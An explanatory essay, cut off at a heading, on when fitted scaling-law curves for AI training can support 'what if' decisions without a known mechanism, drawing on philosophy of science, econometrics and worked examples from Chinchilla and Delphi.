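# When Can a Fitted Trend Curve Guide Decisions about AI Training without a Mechanism?

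## What is a fitted trend curve, and what is it asked to do?

A fitted trend curve is an equation that relates an outcome of AI training, such as how well a model predicts text, to a quantity the developer controls, such as the model's size or the amount of data. Developers estimate the equation's constants from finished training runs, then use it to predict the results of runs they have not made. A scaling law is a fitted trend curve, usually a power law, that its users claim holds beyond the sizes on which they fitted it. In a power law, every tenfold increase in the input shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor. Developers rely on such curves mainly because large training runs are expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once,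 so developers have to learn from small ones.

### Training, loss and the recipe

A language model goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave acceptably.

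The usual measure of success in pretraining is the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Because the loss is an average, it can hide differences within the test data. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that aggregate test sets give clean trends but obscure gaps between different kinds of text. The loss also does not measure whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

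A training recipe is everything a developer sets when training a model. Marin's published model description, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, gives a fairly complete recipe for one model in Delphi, a family the Marin team trained to study scaling. It lists the architecture (33 layers, 6.7 billion parameters), the tokenizer that cuts up the text, and a data mixture of web pages, code and mathematical writing. It also gives the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting parameters, and a schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. The learning rate rises over the first tenth of training and falls over the last fifth. Marin stopped after pretraining and did no safety training. Recipes can also change during training. In a retrospective on a different model, with 8 billion parameters, Marin reports that the team chose the training phases as timelines shifted and new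 datasets appeared, rather than planning them in advance.

### The two-variable law

The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, gives the final pretraining loss L for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty from using a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the penalty from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks.

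To estimate the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Any choice of constants gives a predicted loss for every run. A program compares the logarithm of each prediction with the logarithm of the measured loss, adds up the penalties for the errors, and adjusts the constants until the total stops falling. The penalty, called the Huber loss, grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, which limits how much a few unusual runs can shift the curve. Because the search can settle on a poor solution, the researchers repeated it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

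The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the tokens to 2.8 trillion cuts the data penalty to 0.134, which lowers the loss by about 0.03 and the perplexity from 6.94 to 6.74. Doubling the parameters instead would lower the loss by a little under 0.02. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so either doubling requires the same compute, and by these constants doubling the data reduces the loss more.

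The same reasoning gives the best split of any fixed compute budget between model size and data. With N × D held constant, a slightly larger model is trained on slightly less data, and the loss is lowest where the effects of these two changes on it cancel, at α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). If that power is one half, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

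In the equation, D counts tokens, and no term records how they differ. The predicted drop in loss is 0.03 whether the second 1.4 trillion tokens come from the original mixture, from spam, or from a second pass over the first 1.4 trillion. Any effect of the data beyond its quantity is included in the constants, along with the effects of the rest of the training recipe. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned of this in their own earlier law, where some constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning.

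Some changes to training move the constants more than others. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web dataset called C4 and on computer code, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. Both are close to the original result, so their advice on splitting a budget held for considerably different text. They limit the claim to training that goes through the data no more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training that repeats the data in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, and found that existing recipes overfit a fixed dataset as models grew. Tuning the regularization, with a weight decay (a pull on parameters towards zero) 30 times stronger than standard practice, restored a steady power law in model size. Whether a bigger model helped therefore depended on a setting that is not in the equation.

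### From 2020 to 2026

Kaplan and colleagues found power laws for model size, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised putting most of any extra compute into size, so that with ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the 2020 study's use of one learning-rate schedule length for all its runs, which understated how well shorter training could do. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work attributes the gap to how each team counted parameters and compute and how it tuned the optimizer. On either account, two careful teams gave opposing advice because of choices that appear in neither equation.

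The 2022 constants also turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs by reading positions and colours off a published chart, then refitted the equation. They found that the original search for the constants had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and had reported an implausibly small uncertainty that would have taken about 600,000 runs to justify. The published equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refitted one about 20. The error did no harm because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split in two other ways, which agreed with the lower figure. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the same chart and confirmed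 both the wider uncertainty and the equal-growth rule.

Two sets of constants can give similar forecasts of the loss but different predictions about which change would reduce it more. For the model in the example, the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) give a loss of 1.974 instead of 1.937, a difference of under 2%. But the predicted reduction in loss from doubling the tokens falls by about two-fifths, from 0.029 to 0.017, and no longer exceeds the reduction from doubling the parameters.

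In 2026, researchers worked on the shape of the curve as well as its constants. The 2022 law adds the two penalties separately, so the value of extra data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two penalties to a further power k, which lets size and data interact. When k = 1, the new form is the same as the old law. They tested both forms on runs larger than any used in the fit. On their own grid of models, the new form reduced the average error for the three largest runs from 5.17% to 0.70%. On Farseer, a grid from another team, it reduced the error for the seven largest runs only slightly, from 2.46% to 2.31%. In a separate test on the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute, with both laws fitted only to runs that used less, the error fell from 2.34% to 0.60%. The new form did about as well as the old on Hoffmann and colleagues' original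 measurements.

At a loss of 1.94, an error of 2.34% is 0.045, which is more than the loss would fall if the number of tokens doubled. An error of 0.60% is about 0.012. The old law accounted for over 99% of the variation in loss on runs inside the fitted range, and its larger errors appeared only outside that range.

More than one curve may also fit the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When the resulting curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread came from poor searching, because the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better searching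 does not eliminate the spread, since two fits to synthetic data that were within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. The factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat at high compute, so a small difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute.

Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin registered a forecast of the largest Delphi run's final loss before the result was known, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Across seven held-out Delphi runs, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the team's forecasts, compared with 0.149 for a plain fit of the 2022 equation. Skill in fitting explains part of this accuracy, and so does the design of the suite, in which models of all sizes share a single recipe.

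### Three requests made of a curve

A forecast like Delphi's predicts what the next model will be like if current practice continues. For data, it might predict the loss that a run with ten times the compute will reach on the same mixture of text. For safety fine-tuning, it might predict the share of harmful requests that the next, larger model will refuse after the same safety training as the last one. Nothing changes except scale, so the trend only has to hold beyond the curve's last data point.

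Safety outcomes are harder to forecast because they are behaviours, and behaviour can stay the same while the loss improves. Marin found that the accuracy of Delphi models on several benchmarks stayed near chance below about 10^21 operations. It therefore forecast a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, and converted that into accuracy with a second curve fitted to other models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this two-step method and found that the smooth quantity followed scale much less cleanly in model families that had been trained further after pretraining. Safety fine-tuning is a form of this further training.

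Developers also want to know the effect of a change they are considering. They may want to know how the loss would change if code made up a quarter of the training text instead of a tenth. Or they may want to know how many harmful requests a model would still answer, and how many harmless ones it would start to refuse, if they doubled the number of refusal examples. These changes are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one part of the recipe, and their effects are measured against the unchanged recipe. The two-variable law may be able to answer such questions about N and D, because the experimenters set both at many values. It can't predict the effect of changing the share of code, because that share is not in the equation. A fitted curve can predict the effect of changing an input only if the relation keeps holding, with the same constants, when somebody deliberately changes that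 input. This property is called invariance.

The last use of a fitted curve is to estimate how a particular past model would have turned out under a different training recipe. The classic case is Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The 2022 equation gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with roughly the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained that smaller model, Chinchilla. Its perplexity on a test set of Wikipedia text was 7.16, better than Gopher's 7.75, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. These results support the curve, but Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and slightly different proportions of data, so some of the gain may have come from those changes.

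With safety fine-tuning, the backward-looking question is often about a single incident. If a released model gave a user dangerous instructions, for example, we might ask whether it would have refused had its developer used twice as many refusal examples. A curve fitted to average refusal rates can at best estimate what share of similar requests a model trained that way would have refused, not whether it would have refused this one. Both this question and the one about a planned change are counterfactual, because they concern a recipe other than the one the developer used.

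### Curves and mechanisms

None of these tasks includes explaining why the curve has its shape. That explanation would be a mechanism, an account of the parts and steps by which a change in training produces a change in behaviour. The scaling law has no agreed mechanism, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power-law fall in loss as still unclear. Zhao and Ren (2026) set out one of the candidates in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, in which text contains features ranked from common to rare. A model trained on a small dataset sees only the common features, and its remaining loss comes from the features it has not seen. If a feature of rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^−z and matters to prediction in proportion to r^−b, the data penalty falls as a power law with exponent (b − 1)/z. The derivation assumes that a model learns a feature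 the first time it appears, which is surely too simple. But an account of this kind at least indicates how a new data mixture would change the curve's exponent, by changing how often each feature appears.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) liken scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as simple regularities that a deeper theory should one day explain. They hope for a physics of training, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computations to explain, predict or change its behaviour. To understand refusals, for example, a researcher would look for the internal components that respond to a harmful request, then disable them and see whether the model complies. This experiment requires an existing model, but a developer choosing a training recipe needs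 to know about a model that hasn't been trained yet.

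## When can an equation answer "what if" without a mechanism?

We can use an invariant equation to answer "what if" questions even if it is not a law of nature and nobody knows why it holds. The philosopher James Woodward (2000) developed this view in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* for fields such as biology and economics, where most useful generalisations have exceptions. Whether an equation is invariant depends largely on what counts as deliberately changing an input.

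### Invariance under intervention

Woodward illustrates the problem with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the reading is a good predictor of the weather. If someone instead set the dial high or low at random and nailed it in place, storms would come and go as before, and the correlation between readings and storms would disappear. "If the reading fell, a storm would follow" is therefore a sound forecast when the barometer is left alone, but it doesn't tell anyone how to cause a storm.

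Among AI training runs that share a recipe, those with a low loss at the halfway point usually end with a low loss. But if a developer lowers the halfway loss by cutting the learning rate early, the final loss will often be higher as a result.

The random number generator matters because many other ways of moving the dial would not test its effect. For Woodward, a manipulation of an input X tests its effect on an outcome Y only if it affects Y through X alone and is uncorrelated with the other causes of Y. A drug trial fails this test if the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with, or if they learn that they are getting it and hope alone makes them better. A developer who doubles the training tokens by adding cleaner text makes a similar mistake, since cleaner text would lower the loss even if the number of tokens stayed the same. Comparisons between different companies' models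 usually have this problem too, because the larger models tend to have newer data and methods.

Woodward counts an equation as invariant if it still holds under at least some interventions on its own inputs. Holding under other changes is not enough. For example, if all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day were dimes, that would have stayed true under a different leadership in China, but adding a penny to the pocket would have made it false.

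An equation that passes Woodward's test can still fail when background conditions change. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* uses a separate term, stability, for how well a causal relation withstands such changes, and gives two genetic examples. The abnormality behind Huntington's disease leads to the disease in nearly every environment, while the mutation behind malignant hyperthermia has its effect only under general anaesthesia. A scaling law can likewise hold across a wide range of model sizes and then fail when a developer changes a background setting such as weight decay.

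### The plant equation

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give an example of an equation that is useful without any biology. Suppose that the height Y of a plant depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it gets:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U stands for everything else that affects height. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, then 3 more litres over the season should make the plant 6 centimetres taller. If the plant does grow roughly that much taller when a gardener gives it 3 more litres, the equation has correctly answered a "what if" question. The gardener can use the equation to decide how much to water without knowing anything about roots.

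The equation holds only over a narrow range and only for some ways of watering. A high-pressure hose can deliver the right number of litres and wreck the plant. Hitchcock and Woodward say that this is not really an intervention on the amount of water, because the jet itself damages the plant. A gardener who pours on all the water on the last day of the season gets little extra growth. The equation fails in this case because X₁, the total for the season, is too coarse an input. An equation with a separate input for each week's water would hold under more kinds of change.

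The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues had this second kind of fault. The loss after a given number of tokens also depends on the learning-rate schedule, so the token count was too coarse an input, like the season's total water.

We can often widen an equation's range by turning a background condition into an input. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's theory takes the planet's mass and radius as inputs, so it also covers a fall on Mars. Newton had no mechanism for gravity, so widening an equation's range does not always require one.

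Hitchcock and Woodward expect that a theory of plant physiology would hold more widely and explain more than the plant equation. But they add that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalisations fitted to data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. A gardener who stays within the tested range may well do better with the equation.

### The Lucas critique

Equations about people are more fragile than equations about plants because people respond to the reasons behind a policy. Woodward discusses a study of the *Manchester Union Leader*, a very conservative newspaper in New Hampshire. Moving from below-average to above-average coverage was associated with a 22% increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. The paper could probably use this relation to sway elections as long as it kept backing the same sort of candidate. If new owners began to endorse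 liberals, readers might well stop following its advice.

Economists had recognised the general problem long before, because governments wanted to use fitted equations to set policy. In *Interview with James Heckman*, the economist credits Ragnar Frisch with setting the agenda for this work in the 1930s. Frisch used the word "autonomy" for what Woodward calls invariance. His student Trygve Haavelmo gave the best-known illustration in 1944. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between a car's accelerator position and its top speed. A driver can use that relation to reach a chosen speed on the same road, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine.

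In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz defined a relation as structural if it stays the same under a certain class of policy interventions, as Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. Such a relation can support forecasts for policies in that class. So it makes little sense to ask whether a scaling law is structural without specifying which changes to the training recipe are being considered.

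The most famous warning came in 1976, when Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticized how economists used large fitted models to compare policies. Lucas said that earlier writers had anticipated most of his argument. His main example was the Phillips curve, a relation in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Many economists had taken it to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

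Lucas built a small model to show how a real pattern in the data could mislead them. Each producer sees the price of its own goods but not the general level of prices. When its own price rises, it can't tell whether demand for its goods has grown, in which case it should produce more, or whether all prices are rising, in which case it should not. It guesses, and produces somewhat more. In simplified form, the result for the whole economy is:

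output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and a researcher who plots output against inflation finds a straight line with slope s. Suppose average inflation has been 2% and the government raises it permanently to 6%. The fitted line predicts a permanent gain in output of four times s. But producers come to expect 6%, so the difference between actual and expected inflation returns to zero on average, and the gain disappears.

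The slope s can change too. In Lucas's model, it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two variances start out equal and an erratic policy triples σ², the fraction falls from one half to one quarter, because producers learn that most of the price changes they see are only inflation.

Lucas accepted that the large economic models forecast well. Forecasters kept re-estimating the constants and correcting for recent errors, so they could follow a drifting relation a few quarters ahead. But he concluded that using the models to compare policies was invalid, however good the forecasts were. Similarly, Marin's accurate forecast for Delphi is little evidence about what would happen under a different recipe.

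Evidence from economics on how far the constants move in practice is mixed. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy sharply to bring down inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect constants to move when policy changes, but we still have to measure how far and how fast each relation moves.

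Lucas's own reason applies only weakly to pretraining, since a body of text has no expectations about what a developer will do. It applies better to safety fine-tuning, because people who want harmful answers will try new requests once a model refuses the old ones. A curve fitted to last year's requests could therefore shift because of the training it was meant to guide.

### Marschak's Maxim

Giving advice doesn't always require a full theory of behaviour, although the critique, taken strictly, seems to imply that it does. Jacob Marschak had already explained in 1953 that many decisions depend only on some combination of a theory's constants, which is often easier to estimate than the separate constants. Heckman calls this principle Marschak's Maxim. The combination still has to be invariant to the policy in question.

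Heckman's example is a government considering a small expansion of college attendance. To judge whether this is worth the cost, it needs to know the average gain for students who are undecided about going. It can estimate this from how average earnings change as the share of people attending college rises, as long as the rise is caused by something that doesn't otherwise affect earnings, such as a change in tuition. It doesn't need to work out separately what everybody would earn with and without a degree.

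Similarly, under the 2022 scaling law, a developer who wants to know how fast model size should grow with compute needs only the ratio β/(α + β), not the constants E, A and B. The ratio is 0.45 with the published exponents and 0.51 with the corrected ones. Another method that Hoffmann and colleagues used needs none of the law's five constants. They trained models of several sizes with the same compute and saw which had the lowest loss.

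Economists also had practical reasons to prefer less structure. Heckman describes how fully specified models of behaviour sometimes produced absurd estimates in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared estimates from standard methods with the results of a job training experiment, and many economists concluded that the methods could not reproduce those results. Heckman and a colleague replied in 1989 that some of the models did not fit the data from before the programme began, and that the models that did came close to the experimental results. This suggests that theories of how people behave need testing as much as fitted curves do.

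### Three policy problems

The further a decision departs from what people have already tried, the more structure it needs. Heckman separates three problems on this basis.

Judging a policy that has already been tried, in the place where it was tried, requires the least knowledge of the mechanism. A randomised experiment can do this with very little theory, and so can a developer who trains two models the same way except for adding some refusal examples to one model's training data. But the result is specific to the change that was tested. Cutting tuition from $10,000 to $8,000 may attract different students from cutting it from $4,000 to $2,000, so the gains may differ.

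To apply a result in a new setting, we need some reason to think the relevant constants are the same there. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that reduced severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often used the food in place of what they would otherwise have eaten, so it did not add to the diets of mothers and children. The project also aimed its advice at mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. A developer faces the same problem when moving from a small model to a large one, or from one body of text to another.

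Forecasting the effect of an untried policy needs the most structure, because there are no data on that policy and we have to connect it to one that has been tried. Suppose a government wants to know how many more students would go to college if graduates' expected earnings rose, in a country where those earnings have never changed. If students decide by subtracting the cost of college from the expected gain in earnings, then a $1,000 increase in the gain should have the same effect as a $1,000 cut in tuition. The government could then use past tuition changes to forecast the effect of higher earnings.

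The only theory in this forecast is the subtraction. It leaves out nearly everything about how students think, but the forecast fails if the subtraction is wrong, for instance because students give more weight to a tuition bill than to a distant salary. A developer could forecast the effect of an untried data filter in the same way, but only after someone had shown that such filters do nothing except make each token worth a fixed number of ordinary tokens, say 1.2.

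### The extrapolator's circle

Developers constantly use experiments on small models to make decisions about large ones. They train a small, cheap model, called a proxy model, to learn what a change would do to a large one. This kind of extrapolation faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

Suppose a toxicologist uses rats to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people. The rats are a good guide only if the chemical acts in the same relevant ways in both species. To show that it does, the toxicologist has to find out how it acts in people, and would then no longer need the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised a similar objection to animal research in the 1990s. They thought animals could suggest hypotheses about people but were a poor basis for predictions. Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009) later argued in *Are animal models predictive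 for humans?* that animal tests fall far short of predicting human responses to drugs and other chemicals.

The distinction between suggesting and predicting is also useful for proxy models. *Behavioral models in psychopathology*, which builds on LaFollette and Shanks, describes how researchers usually begin with exploratory models and treat a model as predictive only after it has produced reliable and reproducible data. Similarly, a small training run could be a sensible way to choose three data mixtures to try at a larger scale, even if nobody would trust it to choose the final mixture.

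Steel avoids the circle by comparing the two systems only where they are likely to differ. Researchers first trace the steps of the process in the animal, then check in people the steps where a difference is likely. Often they can concentrate on late steps that any effect must pass through, since earlier differences matter only if they show up there. His example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats far more readily than in mice. The first stage of metabolism was similar in rats, mice and people. In the second stage, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to the danger for people.

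Howick and colleagues reply that this does not escape the circle. The comparison relies on studies of human metabolism, and they argue that these make the rodent work redundant. That conclusion seems hasty because, as they point out themselves, the study that favoured rats over mice used human blood samples in a laboratory and recorded no clinical outcomes. The rat experiments could show that the poison causes tumours, which that study could not have shown by itself. A limited check on the target and a full experiment on the stand-in can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone.

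A harder objection they raise is that Steel's method works only if researchers have found all the steps that matter, which they may not have. Doctors used to give heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were thought to lead to sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, researchers stopped the drugs after ten months. By then, 4.5% of the patients on two of the drugs had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs had some harmful effect that nobody had traced.

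Howick and colleagues still think mechanisms can be useful, often as a warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down and works less well in frail old people, so doctors had reason to suspect it might harm them before prescribing it.

AI developers can partly avoid the circle in a way that toxicologists can't. There is no smooth series of species from rats to people, but a developer can train models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters and see whether a change has the same effect at each size. The results at each size then test the predictions made from the size below. The last step, to a model that is too expensive to train twice, still relies on the pattern continuing. Steel's advice can help developers focus on the parts of the recipe that are most likely to behave differently in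 the large run, such as the learning rate or the number of times the data repeat.

### What a law explains without a mechanism

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver reject the strong form of some philosophers' view that a curve explains nothing without a known mechanism, even if it gives the right answers. They do so although Carl Craver is a prominent defender of mechanistic explanation. They agree that some regularities explain nothing. For example, high tide regularly follows low tide but isn't caused by it, since both depend on the position of the moon.

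The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, is different. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps explain why, because heating the gas makes it expand. But we need an account of molecules to explain why the law holds.

Likewise, if the two-variable scaling law is invariant, it can help explain why a model trained on more tokens reached a lower loss. It can't explain why the exponent β is about 0.37 rather than 0.2. That would take something like Zhao and Ren's account, in which β depends on how rare the features of text are. Like Anna, a developer who only wants to know how more tokens would affect the loss can use the law without that account.

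### Five conditions

A fitted curve can support a decision about a change to the recipe, without a mechanism, when all of these hold:

1. The quantity that the developer wants to change is an input to the equation.
2. The runs behind the fit varied that quantity independently of the other things that affect the outcome.
3. The new value is inside the tested range or close to it.
4. The constants stay the same when the developer makes the change.
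5. The decision needs no more than the curve gives, in precision and in subject.

The stability of the constants is the hardest of these to establish, because a good fit to past runs does not guarantee it. The best evidence comes from making the change at least once, perhaps at a smaller scale, and checking whether the old constants still predict the result. A well-tested mechanism could also be a reason to expect that they will.

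The two-variable law works well for a simple change. Suppose a developer has a model with 1 billion parameters and wants to double its training tokens from 20 billion to 40 billion, using fresh text from the same mixture. The number of tokens, D, is an input to the law, the experimenters varied it separately from the number of parameters, N, and both values are well inside the range of the original runs. With the corrected constants, the loss should fall by about 0.080. The published constants give 0.095, so even the faulty fit was off by less than a fifth. A question about the share of code in the mixture fails the first condition, because that share is not an input to the law.

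The need to vary model size and data independently is easy to overlook because forecasts don't require it. If every run had used exactly 20 tokens per parameter and both exponents were 0.35, the size and data penalties would shrink by the same proportion, and the runs would reveal only their sum. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a sum of 0.19 could be 0.08 from size and 0.11 from data, or 0.16 from size and 0.03 from data. Both splits predict the same loss for every future model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. But doubling the tokens alone would cut the loss by 0.024 under the first split and by 0.006 under the second, and more runs at the original ratio couldn't show which was right. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by training models at many different ratios.

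Errors in the constants matter more further from the tested range. Chinchilla had about 4.4 times as many parameters as the largest model in the range that Hoffmann and colleagues report, and was trained on 2.8 times as many tokens as their longest runs. At that scale, the estimated benefit of doubling the tokens differs by about two-fifths between the published and corrected constants, compared with about a sixth for the smaller model above. Chinchilla is arguably still close to the tested range, but a model a hundred times larger would not be.

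Whether the fitted constants still hold depends on what changes. The rule for splitting compute still worked when Hoffmann and colleagues changed the training text, but it applies only to a single pass through the data. Given what Kim and colleagues found about repeated data, a developer who has run out of fresh text and plans a fourth pass should not expect the old constants to hold.

Some decisions also need more than the curve can provide. Growing model size and data at roughly equal rates is fairly safe advice, because several methods give similar estimates of the ratio it depends on. Setting a budget to reach a particular loss is much riskier, because of the ambiguous fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss is not enough to decide how many refusal examples to use, because that decision depends on a different outcome.

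## Does it matter where the models on the curve came from?

To fit a curve, a developer can train a set of models, changing one thing at a time, or test models that other people have already released, which is far cheaper. But the people who made the released models did not vary compute, data and safety training independently of each other, and independent variation is one of the conditions for answering a "what if" question. A curve that relates these models' behaviour to their compute may therefore include the effects of everything else that tends to come with more compute. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when something else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

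### A toy case

Suppose that the share of harmful requests a model answers depends on only two things. It falls by 2 percentage points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and by 8 points with every doubling of the safety fine-tuning data. Companies with bigger budgets buy more of both, so the public models look like this:

| Model | Compute (operations) | Safety examples | Harmful requests answered |
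|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^22 | 10,000 | 40% |
| B | 10^23 | 20,000 | 30% |
| C | 10^24 | 40,000 | 20% |

A researcher who plots harmful answers against compute gets a perfect straight line that falls 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The line is fine for forecasting if the industry carries on in the same way. The next model will then have 10^25 operations of compute and 80,000 safety examples, and it will answer 10% of harmful requests, as the line predicts. But a developer who repeats model C's recipe with ten times the compute and the same 40,000 examples will get 18%, a fall of 2 points instead of the expected 10.

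The fitted slope is the effect of compute itself plus the effect of the safety data that usually comes with it:

fitted slope = 2 + 8 × (doublings of safety data per tenfold increase in compute)

In this example, companies double the safety data with every tenfold increase in compute, so the slope is 10. If they doubled it only once per hundredfold increase, the slope would be 6. If they halved it with every tenfold increase, the slope would be −6, and extra compute would seem to make models more harmful.

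Collecting more public models doesn't help, because a thousand models with the same pattern would only estimate the same slope of 10 more precisely. Knowing how much safety data each company used doesn't help either if compute and safety data always rise in step. In this simple case, one model that breaks the pattern would be enough. A model trained with 10^23 operations and 10,000 safety examples would answer 38% of harmful requests, and comparing it with model A gives the right answer of 2 points.

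### How cheap designs go wrong

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give an exact definition of what the developer in the toy case wanted to know. They call it the recipe-specific treatment effect:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe and a is the change to it. The outcome of interest is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it, and E is the average over random variation between runs. If ψ is model C's recipe and a is a tenfold increase in compute, τ is −2 points. The same change might have a different effect on another recipe.

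The ideal way to measure τ is to train the full-size model several times with the change and several times without it. Almost nobody can afford that for the largest models, so researchers use cheaper designs. König and colleagues judge these designs by four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. An estimate has statistical validity if it is close to what an unlimited sample would give, and internal validity if it is the effect of the change. The slope of 10 in the toy case has excellent statistical validity but no internal validity. External validity means that the effect also holds for the recipe the developer cares about. Construct validity means that the researchers made the change they intended and measured the outcome they intended.

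| Design | What researchers do | Main threat | Other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy models | Make the change to smaller models | External: the effect may differ at full size | Few, if they train enough models |
| Proxy treatments and outcomes | Make a cheaper change to the full-size model, or measure a cheaper outcome | Construct: they may measure a different effect | Few from the substitution itself |
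| Observational studies | Compare models that already exist | Internal: confounding and selection | Statistical, from small samples; external, from averaging over unlike recipes |
| Single-run studies | Compare parts of one training run, or add known signals to it | Internal: one part may affect another | External, when an average hides differences between documents; others depend on the method |

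To estimate how much private text a model memorises in pretraining, researchers often use a proxy treatment, fine-tuning a finished model on that text over several passes. The model memorises more this way than it would if it saw the text once early in pretraining and later forgot much of it. König and colleagues conclude that such experiments tend to overestimate the privacy risk.

With proxy models, only a larger run can show whether the effect carries over to full size. Choosing training data with small models raises the same problem and has its own literature, but predictions of pretraining loss under a fixed recipe have a good record. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, covering 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. They tried several learning rates for each combination and kept the best run. They then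 trained five more models, using up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and the law predicted each loss to within 0.66%. Because they had varied model size separately from compute, they could also use the fit to choose a model size for a given budget.

### Observational scaling laws

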